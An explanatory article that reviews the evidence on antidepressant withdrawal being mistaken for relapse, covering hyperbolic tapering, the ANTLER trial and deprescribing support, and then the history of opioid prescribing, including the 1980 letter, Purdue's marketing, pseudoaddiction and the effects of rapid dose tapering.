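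## Antidepressants: withdrawal mistaken for relapse

Almost a fifth of people in Britain and the United States take an antidepressant each year, and many continue for far longer than the 6 to 12 months that guidelines typically recommend after a single episode of depression. *Evidence on antidepressant withdrawal* (Moncrieff, Hobday and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of British users have taken the drugs for more than a year, and almost half of American users for more than five. Some of these people still need the drug, but others have tried to stop, felt terrible, and concluded with their doctor that the depression had come back.

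The average benefit at the start of treatment is modest. *Continuing antidepressants or not*, an article critical of long-term use, puts it at about 2 points more than placebo on a 52-point depression scale in trials lasting 6 to 12 weeks, whereas clinicians would want a difference of 7. Some patients may do much better than average. But trials this short can't show whether the drug still helps in the fifth year, or what happens when the patient stops taking it.

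### How withdrawal came to be called mild and brief

The most widely used antidepressants are SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors), such as citalopram, sertraline and paroxetine. Nerve cells release serotonin into the gap between them, and a transporter protein carries it back. SSRIs block this transporter, so more serotonin stays in the gap, and the receiving cells adapt by reducing their serotonin receptors. If the patient then stops the drug, serotonin falls to its ordinary level while the receptors are still scarce. Horowitz (2022), in *Antidepressant Withdrawal and Helping Patients to Stop Safely*, argues that withdrawal lasts until these adaptations reverse, which may be long after the drug has left the body.

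For about twenty years, doctors were told that antidepressant withdrawal was rarely a serious problem. Horowitz traces this message to 1998, when a drug company assembled a panel of experts who coined the term "discontinuation symptoms" and distributed numerous papers describing them as brief and mild. He considers the term a euphemism meant to stop people from associating antidepressants with benzodiazepines. *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor discontinuation syndrome or withdrawal* quotes a company spokesperson who said the symptoms affected 2 in every 1,000 patients. In 2009 NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, told doctors that the symptoms were "usually mild and self-limiting over about one week", though they could be severe if the drug was stopped abruptly. In 2010 the American Psychiatric Association said they lasted one to two weeks, but acknowledged that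 some patients had them for longer.

Horowitz has a stake in this history. He co-founded a company that helps people come off antidepressants, and according to Psychiatric News' *To Minimize Medication Withdrawal, Taper Slowly* (2021), he took up the subject after trying to stop them himself. He tapered over four months, four times as long as usually advised, and still had insomnia, dizziness and panic attacks so bad that he went back to his full dose. But a double-blind trial that also appeared in 1998 provided evidence against "2 in every 1,000". Researchers interrupted treatment in patients who had taken an SSRI for 11 months on average. *False reassurances based on inadequate data not helpful* (Horowitz, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) reports that within about a week, 66% of those on paroxetine and 60% of those on sertraline had withdrawal symptoms, compared with 14% of those on fluoxetine,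 which leaves the body so slowly that a week without it barely interrupts treatment.

A week of observation can show that withdrawal is common, but not how long it lasts. The belief that it lasts a week is hard to disprove in ordinary practice, because a doctor who holds it will diagnose symptoms that continue into the third week as a relapse, so longer cases are never counted as withdrawal. Horowitz says this kind of misdiagnosis is the most common story on two support websites for people coming off antidepressants, which together had about 900,000 hits a month. The doctor advises stopping within four weeks, the patient becomes ill and restarts, and the doctor diagnoses a relapse and recommends the drug for life.

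The official British position changed in 2019, when the Royal College of Psychiatrists said that doctors should tell patients about "the potential in some people for severe and long-lasting withdrawal symptoms". Horowitz counts this warning as part of informed consent, so patients should hear it before they take the first tablet. In 2020 the college recommended that anyone who had taken the drugs for more than a few weeks taper over months or longer. NICE followed in 2022. Its earlier advice to taper over about four weeks had rested on one study of abrupt stopping and the committee's own sense of a reasonable time, much like the four-week limit on benzodiazepines.

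### Signs that separate withdrawal from relapse

The usual clues to withdrawal are an early start, unfamiliar physical symptoms and quick relief on restarting, and they are most useful together. Suppose a patient comes off venlafaxine over two weeks. Three days after her last capsule, she is dizzy, feels electric shocks in her head when she moves her eyes, and cries at small things. The crying could be depression, but she was never dizzy when she was depressed, and it would be a strange coincidence if a new illness had begun the same week she stopped. If she restarts the drug and feels normal two days later, she has also recovered much too quickly for the drug to have treated a new depression.

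As with tranquillisers, relief after restarting does not prove that the drug was necessary. Fast relief suggests that the symptoms were withdrawal rather than relapse. Horowitz expects withdrawal symptoms to ease within hours to a day or two, while Katharine Wallis, who leads an Australian trial of stopping antidepressants, allows up to a week in Healthed's *Practical guide to deprescribing antidepressants*. Even fast relief isn't conclusive, since someone who expects the tablets to help may feel better for that reason alone.

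Withdrawal can also be mistaken for relapse because of its timing. Fluoxetine can take weeks to leave the body, so withdrawal may begin about when one would expect a relapse. Horowitz adds that some patients have delayed symptoms even with short-acting drugs, for unknown reasons.

Low mood after stopping an antidepressant does not show that depression has returned, because people who took the drug for migraine and had no mental illness can also become anxious and depressed in withdrawal. Doctors can also mistake physical withdrawal symptoms for other illnesses. Patients have told Horowitz and others that they were diagnosed with chronic fatigue syndrome, bowel disease or stroke because of symptoms that later looked like withdrawal.

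A Swiss-led study from September 2026 followed people's emotions and physical symptoms during an antidepressant taper. Dolan (2026) reports in *Emotional distress when stopping antidepressants appears to be due to withdrawal* that surges of anxiety and low mood generally went together with physical withdrawal symptoms such as dizziness. The surges also faded once the dose was stable again, according to Gesund.at's *Antidepressiva* (2026). This pattern fits withdrawal and suggests asking about dizziness before diagnosing depression when mood drops during a taper. But a person who becomes steadily more depressed at an unchanged dose, with no physical symptoms, may well be relapsing.

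### The dispute over how many people have withdrawal symptoms

Published estimates of how many people have withdrawal symptoms range from about one in twelve to more than half. James Davies and John Read produced the best-known high estimate in a 2019 review. They averaged 14 studies of varying design and found that 56% of people who stopped had withdrawal symptoms, with individual studies ranging from 27% to 85%. In the studies that were surveys, 46% of those affected called their symptoms severe. The Mental Elf's *Antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* objects that online surveys probably attract people who had bad experiences. This is a fair objection to the severity figure, but it weakens the overall figure less, because Horowitz reports that the double-blind trials in the review alone give 54%.

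The other objection is that people get headaches and sleep badly whether or not they have stopped a drug. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (Henssler et al., 2024) therefore included people who had stopped a placebo. It reviewed 79 studies, covering 16,532 people who stopped an antidepressant and 4,470 who stopped a placebo. At least one symptom followed in 31% of those who stopped an antidepressant and 17% of those who stopped a placebo. The difference was about 15 percentage points, or one person in six or seven. In the randomised trials that contained both groups, it was 8 percentage points. Severe symptoms followed in 2.8% of people after an antidepressant and 0.6% after a placebo.

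Moncrieff, Davies, Read, Horowitz and colleagues re-examined the original studies and found that most had not properly looked for withdrawal. The main estimate of 31% came from 62 groups of patients. For 52 of these groups, the studies relied on complaints that patients volunteered, on open questions or a clinician's judgement, or gave no method. Patients report very little unless asked. In a trial of a chiropractic treatment that Moncrieff and colleagues cite, researchers who asked about side effects found 88 times as many as those who waited for patients to mention them.

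Many of the studies were also relapse-prevention trials, in which researchers can record withdrawal symptoms as relapse. Moncrieff and colleagues judged this risk high in 11 of the 62 groups and low in only 13. A patient whose withdrawal was recorded as relapse could make the drug look both more effective and easier to stop.

They then repeated the analysis with the five studies whose researchers had asked about withdrawal systematically, and got 55%. That figure was based on only 601 people, with a margin of error from 31% to 81%. None of the five studies had a placebo group.

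Baethge, Bschor and Henssler (2025), in *Double counting, double standards*, replied that this excluded 97% of the patients and the most important comparison. They pointed to a trial in which 44% of people reported symptoms on a standard withdrawal questionnaire after stopping a placebo, so without a control group, a questionnaire can indicate withdrawal in people who don't have it. The five studies also focused disproportionately on paroxetine and the venlafaxine family, which are among the hardest antidepressants to stop. Moncrieff and colleagues had found some real errors in the original review, including 947 patients counted twice, but Baethge and colleagues say correcting all of them still gives 31%.

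A further review by Kalfas and colleagues (2025) offers only limited support for the lower estimate. They did not calculate an overall rate. Baethge and colleagues report that the most common symptom, dizziness, affected 7.5% of people, and that those who stopped a drug had about one more symptom, on a list of 43, than those who stopped a placebo. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that the main analysis used 11 studies, and in ten of them people had taken the drug for three months or less. The eleventh tested agomelatine, which causes little or no withdrawal.

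Henssler's review has a milder version of the same problem. Its patients had taken antidepressants for 23 weeks on average, and only nine groups consisted mostly of patients who had taken one for a year or longer. Follow-up for symptoms then typically lasted two weeks. More than four million people in Britain have taken antidepressants for over two years, and they are the people doctors most need to advise.

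The main dispute is whether longer use makes withdrawal more likely. Baethge and colleagues point out that none of three recent meta-analyses found a statistically significant link. Horowitz and colleagues reply that these analyses couldn't be expected to find one because nearly everyone in the data took the drug for only a few months, just as a study of people in their twenties would not show that dementia becomes more common with age. They cite a survey of patients in England's public therapy service, in which the odds of withdrawal were ten times higher after more than two years of use than after less than six months. Only 18% of those invited responded, which could easily have inflated the absolute rates of withdrawal. The low response rate is less likely to explain such a large difference between the groups, unless long-term users who had a bad experience were especially keen to reply.

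The low estimates are probably roughly right for people who take an antidepressant for a few months, but too low for those who take one for years. The 1998 trial is useful evidence because it had a comparison group and its patients had been treated for about 11 months. If we treat fluoxetine as a stand-in for a placebo, the interruption caused symptoms in about half of the people on paroxetine or sertraline. However, those patients stopped abruptly, and some people have been taking these drugs for ten or twenty years, a group for which no good estimate exists.

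The dispute about severity is even harder to settle. Subtracting the placebo group's rate of symptoms counts a mild headache after a placebo the same as dizziness that makes someone fall over, so it can hide a difference in severity. Henssler's figures for severe symptoms avoid that problem, but 11 of the 19 studies behind them counted symptoms as severe only if the patient left the trial or had an event serious enough for formal reporting, such as a hospital admission. Most people would call their withdrawal severe well before that point. Even on these figures, if four million long-term users all stopped, about 88,000 more people would have severe symptoms than if they had all been stopping a placebo.

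### The hyperbolic taper

In the usual taper, the patient reduces the dose by equal amounts, for example from 20 mg to 15, 10, 5 and then nothing. Many patients say that the last part is by far the hardest. Mark Horowitz and the pharmacologist David Taylor offered an explanation in *Tapering of SSRI treatment to mitigate withdrawal symptoms* (2019), using brain scans that show what share of serotonin transporters a given dose blocks. This share is called occupancy, and it follows a simple formula:

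occupancy = maximum × dose / (dose + half-saturation dose)

The half-saturation dose produces half the maximum occupancy. Far below that dose, doubling the amount of drug nearly doubles the effect, but far above it, extra drug adds little because most of the transporters it can block are already blocked.

For citalopram, a maximum serotonin transporter occupancy of 92% and a half-saturation dose of 2.9 mg closely reproduce Horowitz and Taylor's figures. Occupancy is 86% at 40 mg (92 × 40 / 42.9) and 80% at 20 mg (92 × 20 / 22.9), so halving the higher dose lowers occupancy only slightly. At 5 mg, occupancy is still 58% (92 × 5 / 7.9), and going from 5 mg to zero removes all of it. This final step removes a quarter as much drug as the halving did but lowers occupancy about ten times as much.

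To plan a hyperbolic taper, one uses the same formula in reverse, choosing equal steps in occupancy and calculating the doses that produce them. The table uses Horowitz's figures to compare the two approaches for a person who starts on 20 mg.

| Step | Equal cuts in dose | Fall in occupancy | Equal cuts in occupancy | Fall in occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 15 mg | 3 points | 20 to 5.4 mg | 20 points |
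| 2 | 15 to 10 mg | 6 points | 5.4 to 2.3 mg | 20 points |
| 3 | 10 to 5 mg | 13 points | 2.3 to 0.8 mg | 20 points |
| 4 | 5 to 0 mg | 58 points | 0.8 to 0 mg | 20 points |

Four steps would be too few for many patients. Doctors who use the method often cut a percentage of the most recent dose each time, which gives roughly the same curve. Getting from 20 mg to 0.6 mg by cutting 10% a month takes about 33 months, and Horowitz says people often need two to three years. NICE suggests much larger cuts, such as half of the previous dose, then perhaps a quarter as the dose gets low.

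The evidence supports the general shape of the formula's curve well, but it is weaker at the low doses that matter most. Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm (2021), in *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants*, collected 17 imaging studies of ten drugs and found the same flattening curve, with a plateau near 80% at about the lowest dose that doctors normally prescribe. But the studies had only 294 participants in total, and for citalopram, researchers had scanned just two people at each of 1, 2.5 and 5 mg. The original study put the half-saturation dose at 3.4 mg, not 2.9, which changes the numbers slightly but hardly affects the curve's shape. Nobody in these studies had taken their antidepressant for more than ten weeks when scanned, so it is uncertain how well the curve describes a person who has taken one for fifteen years.

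The argument also assumes that equal falls in occupancy cause roughly equal amounts of withdrawal, which the scans did not test. Sudhakar Selvaraj and colleagues objected in 2019 that an earlier trial had found no correlation, for any individual SSRI, between the fall in blood levels and withdrawal symptoms. In their reply, Horowitz and Taylor (2019) argued that the drugs that leave the blood fastest cause the quickest and worst withdrawal. That is a good reason to think the speed of the fall matters, but a comparison between drugs doesn't show that a given patient will do better on the right-hand side of the table than on the left.

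Only a randomised trial can show that. In January 2026, researchers registered what appears to be the first to directly compare linear and hyperbolic tapers, according to the registry record on Syfrah. The trial aims to recruit 150 adults who have recovered from depression and taken an antidepressant for at least six months. Every two weeks, one group will cut the dose by half of the minimum effective dose, and the other by 20 to 25% of the dose. The main outcome is the share who either fail to stop on schedule or restart within 16 weeks. The trial should finish in September 2027, so there are no results yet.

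Even a clear result may be hard to interpret. The linear taper lasts 4 to 10 weeks and the hyperbolic taper 12 to 20, so if the hyperbolic group does better, the reason could be the shape of the taper or the extra time. Patients will also know which taper they are on, so their expectations may affect the result. Still, the trial will show whether, in practice, the hyperbolic schedule should replace the usual one.

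Some guidelines already include hyperbolic tapering. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' 2020 advice gives hyperbolic schedules, and NHS Scotland's *Significant difficulty or fears withdrawing SSRI/SNRI* has tables of doses that end at fractions of a milligram. *Antidepressant prescribing in Australian primary care* reports that Australia's general practitioners' college accepts guidelines that recommend the method, while the psychiatrists' college calls it impractical. The method is difficult in practice because tablets don't come in doses such as 0.8 mg, so patients have to use a liquid, go to a specialist pharmacy or crush tablets themselves. That effort seems reasonable for someone who has already failed to stop on an ordinary taper. It is less clear that everyone needs to make it, as many people stop without much trouble.

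### ANTLER and the meaning of a relapse

The best evidence on what happens when long-term users stop comes from ANTLER, a British trial that switched half of its patients to a placebo. *Maintenance or Discontinuation of Antidepressants in Primary Care* (Lewis et al., 2021) reports the main results. The 478 patients came from 150 general practices, and most had taken their antidepressant for more than three years.

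Within a year, 56% of those who stopped had relapsed, compared with 39% of those who continued. At any given time during the year, people in the stopping group who were still well were about twice as likely to relapse as those still well in the other group (hazard ratio 2.06). One in six people who stopped had a relapse they would otherwise have avoided. The double-blind design and the size of the effect leave little doubt that stopping caused more recorded relapses.

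It is much less certain how many of the additional relapses were depression rather than withdrawal. People who stopped also had more withdrawal symptoms, and the difference was largest at 12 weeks, when the two groups also differed most in depression and anxiety. At that point, 44% of those who stopped said they felt worse, compared with 21% of those who continued. Both differences in symptoms shrank later in the year. Withdrawal that faded would produce this pattern, but so would a real relapse followed by treatment, because 39% of the stopping group were back on a prescribed antidepressant by the end of the year. The trial's full report, *Antidepressant medication to prevent depression relapse in primary care*, recommends further research to separate withdrawal from depression in the first weeks of a taper.

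The trial may also have missed early withdrawal symptoms. A response to The BMJ's *Half of people who stopped long term antidepressants relapsed within a year* argues that some patients could have had symptoms from as early as week 5, which might have improved before the week 12 questionnaire. Patients who stopped also guessed their group correctly more often than those who continued. Someone who feels dizzy and works out that he is on placebo may expect to become depressed and report his mood accordingly.

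Out of every 100 people in ANTLER who stopped their antidepressant, 56 relapsed, but about 39 would have relapsed anyway. Withdrawal mistaken for relapse can therefore explain at most about 17 of the 56, unless stopping also protected some people. The true benefit of long-term treatment is probably somewhere between preventing no relapses, if withdrawal explains all 17, and preventing relapse in about one person in six, if it explains none, but ANTLER's results don't show where.

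Psychiatrists disagree about which end is more likely. *Continuing antidepressants or not* holds that there is no robust evidence that antidepressants prevent relapse. Sameer Jauhar, a psychiatrist at Imperial College London, reads ANTLER as confirmation that they do, and estimates that in good trials people who continue have roughly half the risk of relapse. The absolute figures are useful to a patient whichever view is right. Of the people who stopped, 44% had no relapse during the year, and only about half of those who relapsed chose to go back on an antidepressant. Of those who kept taking the drug, 39% relapsed. The researchers acknowledged in the University of Bristol's *Staying on long-term antidepressants reduces risk of relapse* that they could not tell in advance who would manage without it.

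### Whether support matters as much as speed

ANTLER's patients tapered their medication with little other help. A network meta-analysis published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in January 2026 examined whether people do better if they stop more slowly or have psychological help. This kind of analysis can compare treatments that no trial has tested against each other. If one trial compares abrupt stopping with continuing, and another compares a slow taper plus therapy with continuing, researchers can use both to estimate how the two ways of stopping compare. The analysis combined 76 trials with 17,379 adults, most of whom had recovered from depression. It classed any taper longer than four weeks as slow.

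The table shows the risk of relapse under each strategy relative to stopping abruptly. A ratio of 0.52 means that if 50 of 100 people would relapse after stopping abruptly, about 26 would relapse under that strategy.

| Strategy | Relative risk of relapse | 95% confidence interval | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the usual dose, with psychological support | 0.40 | 0.26 to 0.61 | Moderate |
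| Continue at the usual dose | 0.51 | 0.46 to 0.58 | Moderate |
| Slow taper with psychological support | 0.52 | 0.38 to 0.72 | Moderate |
| Fast taper with psychological support | 0.52 | 0.27 to 1.01 | Low |
| Continue at a reduced dose | 0.62 | 0.42 to 0.92 | Low |
| Stop abruptly, with psychological support | 0.73 | 0.30 to 1.78 | Very low |
| Slow taper alone | 0.81 | 0.56 to 1.18 | Low |

People who tapered slowly with psychological support relapsed about as rarely as people who continued the drug. A slow taper alone did not clearly prevent more relapses than stopping abruptly. It may still help, since the data are consistent with anything from a 44% reduction in relapses to an 18% increase, but the results suggest that tapering slowly is not enough. Fast and slow tapers with support had the same estimated effect on relapse, which suggests that speed is not the most important factor,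 although the evidence for the fast taper is weaker.

The support in these trials was a course of psychological therapy, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or mindfulness-based cognitive therapy. It may work partly by teaching people what to do when their mood drops, so that a bad week during a taper doesn't automatically lead to a new prescription. These therapies can also prevent depression directly.

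The comparison with continuing the drug calls for some caution. The Mental Elf's *Stopping antidepressants safely* notes that only 5% of participants had any psychological support. Jauhar makes a more serious objection in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*: between about a quarter and over half of the people in the groups that tapered slowly with therapy were still taking antidepressants or had restarted them. The low relapse rate in these groups therefore shows that offering a supported taper is fairly safe, partly because people who get into difficulty can go back on the drug. It doesn't show how often people relapse once they have stopped.

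The analysis also provides little evidence about withdrawal or the hyperbolic taper. The trials measured withdrawal so poorly that symptoms appeared slightly more common in people who continued the drug, presumably because researchers counted side effects as withdrawal symptoms. A "slow" taper could be six weeks of equal dose cuts. Tapers of more than 12 weeks, which the analysts examined separately, also helped only when combined with psychological support.

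Cheaper support has had smaller effects. *Internet and Telephone Support for Discontinuing Long-Term Antidepressants* (Kendrick, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the British REDUCE trial, in which all patients had a review with their family doctor to discuss stopping. Patients of some practices also got a self-help website and phone calls. After six months, 45.5% of those with the extra support had stopped, compared with 41.9% of those without it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, they found essentially no effect, although the margin of error was wide enough that a moderate effect in either direction was still possible. The supported patients had slightly milder withdrawal symptoms and better well-being. Their depression scores were about one point lower on a 27-point scale, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when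 the analysis allowed for missing patients.

Over 40% of people stopped after little more than a conversation with their doctor, which is encouraging, but they were an unusual group. The researchers wrote to 6,725 patients and ended up with 330, all of whom wanted to stop and had a low risk of relapse. In a Dutch trial called PANDA, by contrast, the doctors of 70 patients were sent a letter recommending that the patient stop, along with a taper plan. *Structured Online Support to Inform and Assist Antidepressant Deprescribing in Primary Care* reports that only 6% of these patients stopped, compared with 8% of those whose doctors got no letter. More than half never used the taper plan because they turned the recommendation down after talking to their doctor, often because they feared a relapse or had tried to taper before.

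RELEASE, the Australian trial that Wallis leads, combines hyperbolic taper plans with an attempt to change patients' and doctors' minds. Wallis, Donald and colleagues (2024), in *RELEASE*, describe a plan to recruit 28 general practices in Queensland and randomly assign each one to the intervention or usual care. Patients in the intervention practices get brochures, a decision aid, a taper plan for their own drug and an invitation to a review, and their doctors get training. The researchers assumed when designing the trial that 30% of these patients would stop their antidepressant within a year, compared with 12% under usual care. The main results had not appeared by May 2026, when the team published interviews with some of the patients, and they seem not to have appeared since.

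Moura Ferreira, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, interviewed 31 patients who had received the materials. Twenty had begun to reduce their dose, and eight of them had stopped. Six others had started to taper and then gone back to taking the drug as before. Many did not follow the plan through the lowest doses, either because they thought such tiny amounts couldn't matter or because the small capsules were too expensive or hard to find. Some gave up because of withdrawal symptoms, occasionally under pressure from their families. Patients were more willing to try when their doctor was in favour, and one who felt well and wanted to stop stayed on the drug because the doctor was not convinced.

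The eight who stopped had taken antidepressants for five and a half years on average, and the six who went back had taken them for almost twenty. The groups are far too small to show whether long use makes withdrawal worse, and people who take a drug for twenty years may also have had more severe depression to begin with. But if the full trial finds the same difference, it will be some of the first evidence on the question from people who have taken these drugs for decades.

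## Opioids for chronic pain: false reassurance and rapid dose cuts

Doctors overlooked dependence on benzodiazepines and antidepressants, but they had long known that opioids such as morphine could be addictive. For decades they mostly kept them for short-term severe pain and for dying patients. In the 1990s American doctors began prescribing opioids for years at a time for back pain and arthritis, partly because they believed that patients in pain rarely became addicted. Later, as overdose deaths rose, many doctors cut doses quickly, which seems to have also harmed some patients.

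### The 1980 letter

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* titled "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated With Narcotics". They had searched the files of 39,946 hospital inpatients, roughly a third of whom had received an opioid (Becker and Fiellin, 2017). *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective* reports that they found four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients, or about one in 3,000.

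That may well be right for the people it covers. But a single dose was enough to be included, and the patients were in hospital only briefly, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*. Someone who had two injections of morphine after an appendix operation would have been counted among the 11,882. He would have had little time to become addicted, and his doctor even less time to notice and record it. Cases like his don't show what happens to people who take oxycodone every day for five years.

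In 2017 four researchers in Toronto published an analysis of all 608 citations of the letter they could find. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that 72% of the citing works used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Citations jumped in 1996. CBS News quotes one citing work that described pain patients with no history of drug abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

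An undergraduate could have done this analysis in a few hours, as the Association of Health Care Journalists remarks, but nobody did for 37 years. The Toronto researchers believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears. That is plausible, though citation counts can't show how many doctors prescribed differently as a result. Besides the letter, authors often cited a study that found no addiction among 10,000 burn patients, who were also a poor guide to what happens when people take opioids for back pain for years.

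Estimates of the addiction rate vary widely. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, cite a review in which it ranged from 0 to 50% of patients with chronic pain, and a study in which about 35% of long-term users had met the criteria for opioid use disorder at some point. Szalavitz and colleagues give an upper limit of 8%, which is still more than 200 times the rate in the letter. Because of physical dependence, a patient correctly told that addiction was unlikely could still have found it very hard to stop.

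### How Purdue sold OxyContin

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a tablet that releases oxycodone slowly over 12 hours, in January 1996. Purdue claimed that slow release would control chronic pain better and reduce the drug's potential for abuse, according to *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, a 2026 study of company documents. But the slow release worked only if people swallowed the tablet whole. *Understanding the demographics of the opioid overdose death crisis* explains that anyone who crushed it got the full 12-hour dose at once. Slow release also offers no obvious protection against physical dependence, because a patient who takes two tablets a day as directed always has the drug in their body.

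To promote the drug, Purdue increased its sales force from 318 to 671 people and its list of target doctors from 33,000 to 94,000, according to *Harmful Marketing*. Sales representatives earned an average salary of $55,000, plus annual bonuses of $15,000 to $240,000 for raising sales. The Conversation's *OxyContin* reports that prescriptions of the drug for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002.

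The Massachusetts Attorney General's lawsuit against Purdue, *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*, quotes leaflets that the company wrote or funded. One, from 2008, told doctors that addiction "is not caused by drugs" but arises when susceptible people are exposed to them, mostly through abuse. Another, from 2009, said that "addiction is rare in patients who become physiologically dependent on opioids" for pain control. The second leaflet correctly distinguished dependence from addiction, but it made dependence sound harmless.

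The state also alleges that sales staff encouraged doctors to prescribe to "trustworthy" patients. This would have reassured a careful doctor, but a patient's honesty doesn't affect whether his body adapts to a drug. The complaint is a fiercely worded account of one side's case, but Purdue did plead guilty to misbranding in 2007, and the state puts the payments at nearly $700 million.

### Pseudoaddiction

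Some patients who took opioids for months asked for more, ran out early or demanded a particular drug by name. Many doctors had learned that this could be "pseudoaddiction", meaning behaviour that looks like addiction but comes from undertreated pain, and that the remedy was a higher dose.

David Weissman and David Haddox introduced the term in 1989, in a report on one patient, a 17-year-old with leukaemia who was in hospital with pneumonia and chest pain. His doctors had prescribed 5 mg of morphine every four to six hours as needed. Within days he was asking for doses early, moaning and grimacing. Weissman and Haddox concluded that he was not addicted and that his doctors had given him too little morphine and spaced the doses too far apart. They may well have been right, since he had an obvious source of severe pain and had been taking the drug for only a few days.

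The idea is much less convincing for someone with chronic back pain. Suppose a woman has taken slow-release oxycodone for four months. Each tablet now seems to wear off after nine hours instead of twelve, and she calls her doctor a week early for a new prescription. Her back pain may be undertreated. She may be in withdrawal for the last three hours before each dose, which nearly always causes pain. Or she may be becoming addicted. A higher dose would probably stop the early calls in all three cases, at least for a while.

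Supporters of pseudoaddiction proposed confirming the diagnosis by raising the dose. If the drug-seeking stopped, they concluded that the patient had not been addicted. Greene and Chambers object that people with addictions also stop seeking drugs for a time once they get them. They also describe a 2003 proposal that used the same 12 diagnostic criteria for both conditions. A patient who met three or more was classed as having pseudoaddiction if they were trying to control pain, and as addicted otherwise. Under that definition, someone with back pain could hardly ever count as addicted, however harmful their drug use became.

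By late 2013 the medical database Medline contained 224 articles that mentioned pseudoaddiction, but none had tested whether it existed. Greene and Chambers found that 206 simply accepted the concept, 12 argued for it and six questioned it or treated it as a social judgement. Drug companies had supported 22 of the articles or their authors, and Purdue was among the funders of nine. None of the six sceptical articles listed such support, though this doesn't prove that money changed anyone's conclusions.

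The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* alleges that Purdue told doctors that even injecting drugs and lying could be signs of undertreated pain, an idea known as pseudoaddiction. By 2011, some supporters of the concept had written that doctors were applying it to too many kinds of behaviour and patients, and that a higher dose was often not the best way to reduce pain.

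The benzodiazepine patient who felt ill after a missed dose concluded that he still needed his tablets. Doctors who accepted the idea of pseudoaddiction could go further and take signs of dependence as proof that a patient needed more of the drug, and a higher dose would tend to deepen the dependence.

### Whether opioids worked better than other painkillers

For about twenty years after OxyContin went on sale, nobody ran a randomised trial that compared opioids with other medicines for chronic pain over a year. *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (Krebs, Gravely and colleagues, 2018) reported what was apparently the first such trial, SPACE. Its 240 patients came from veterans' clinics around Minneapolis and had moderate to severe back, hip or knee pain despite taking painkillers. Half got opioids, starting with short-acting morphine, oxycodone or hydrocodone.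 The others started with paracetamol or anti-inflammatory drugs and could move on to several alternatives. In both groups, a pharmacist kept adjusting the medicines to each patient's response.

| After 12 months | Opioids | Other painkillers |
|---|---|---|
| How much pain interfered with life (0–10, lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Pain intensity (0–10, lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Medication-related symptoms (0–19, lower is better) | 1.8 | 0.9 |
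| Patients whose interference score fell by at least 30% | 59% | 61% |

The difference in pain intensity was too small to matter much to a patient, but it favoured the other painkillers. Patients knew which drugs they were taking and before the trial had rated opioids as more effective (7.8 out of 10, against 5.7), so their expectations should have helped the opioid group. Some patients in the other group were eventually given tramadol, a weak opioid, but no more than 11% in any three-month period.

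Opioids did slightly better on anxiety, one of the many secondary measures. Few of the patients were very anxious to begin with, so this may be chance. But it fits what is known about the body's own opioids, which play a part in stress and emotional suffering. A drug that eases distress could seem to be helping even if it does little for a painful knee.

The trial was too small and too short to measure addiction or overdose, and most of the opioid group took fairly low doses. Krebs and colleagues also excluded anyone already taking opioids long term. Their results are a good reason not to start opioids for this kind of pain, but they don't show how to treat a patient who started ten years ago, whose body has adapted to the drug and who may feel much worse without it.

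### The rush to reduce doses

In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, advised doctors to avoid high opioid doses for chronic pain and to taper when the harms outweighed the benefits. The advice left room for judgement, but some states and health systems turned it into strict dose limits with few exceptions, as *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (2022) describes.

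Tapering had already become more common by then. Fenton, Agnoli and colleagues (2019), in *Trends and Rapidity of Dose Tapering Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioid Therapy*, examined insurance records of about 100,000 long-term users. Doctors tapered 10.5% of them in 2008 and 22.4% in 2017. In almost a fifth of tapers, the dose at some point fell by more than 10% a week.

In 2021 Alicia Agnoli and colleagues published the best-known study of what happened to such patients. As Tracy (2021) describes in *Dose Tapering in Patients Prescribed Long-Term Opioids*, the team used insurance records to follow 113,618 people who had taken a stable dose, equivalent to at least 50 mg of morphine a day, for a year or more. They counted a reduction of at least 15% as a taper, and about a quarter of the patients had one within the following year.

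| Events per 100 patients per year | After a taper began | Without a taper |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or emergency visit for overdose or withdrawal | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Hospital or emergency visit for depression, anxiety or a suicide attempt | 7.6 | 3.3 |

If tapering caused the difference, it led to about four more visits of each kind for every 100 people tapered for a year. Patients who tapered from higher doses or tapered faster fared worse. However, slower tapers also carried risk, according to the passages of the study reproduced in Drug War Facts' *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis*.

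The first row of the table counts withdrawal together with overdose. Withdrawal probably increases when doses fall, so the rise in overdoses alone may be smaller than it looks. The second row doesn't have this problem.

Agnoli and colleagues could not show that tapering was the cause. Doctors may have cut the dose because a patient was already in trouble, as may also have happened with the people who died after stopping long-term tranquillisers. The researchers adjusted for earlier overdoses and mental illness, but insurance records would not show that a patient had started drinking or that his wife had left. They also could not tell whether a patient had asked for the taper or had it forced on him.

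The follow-up study *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) partly deals with the first problem by comparing patients with themselves. In the second year after a taper began, the 19,377 patients had 57% more visits for overdose or withdrawal than before the taper, and 52% more mental health crises. This comparison rules out stable differences between patients as an explanation, but not a crisis that began just before the taper and led to it.

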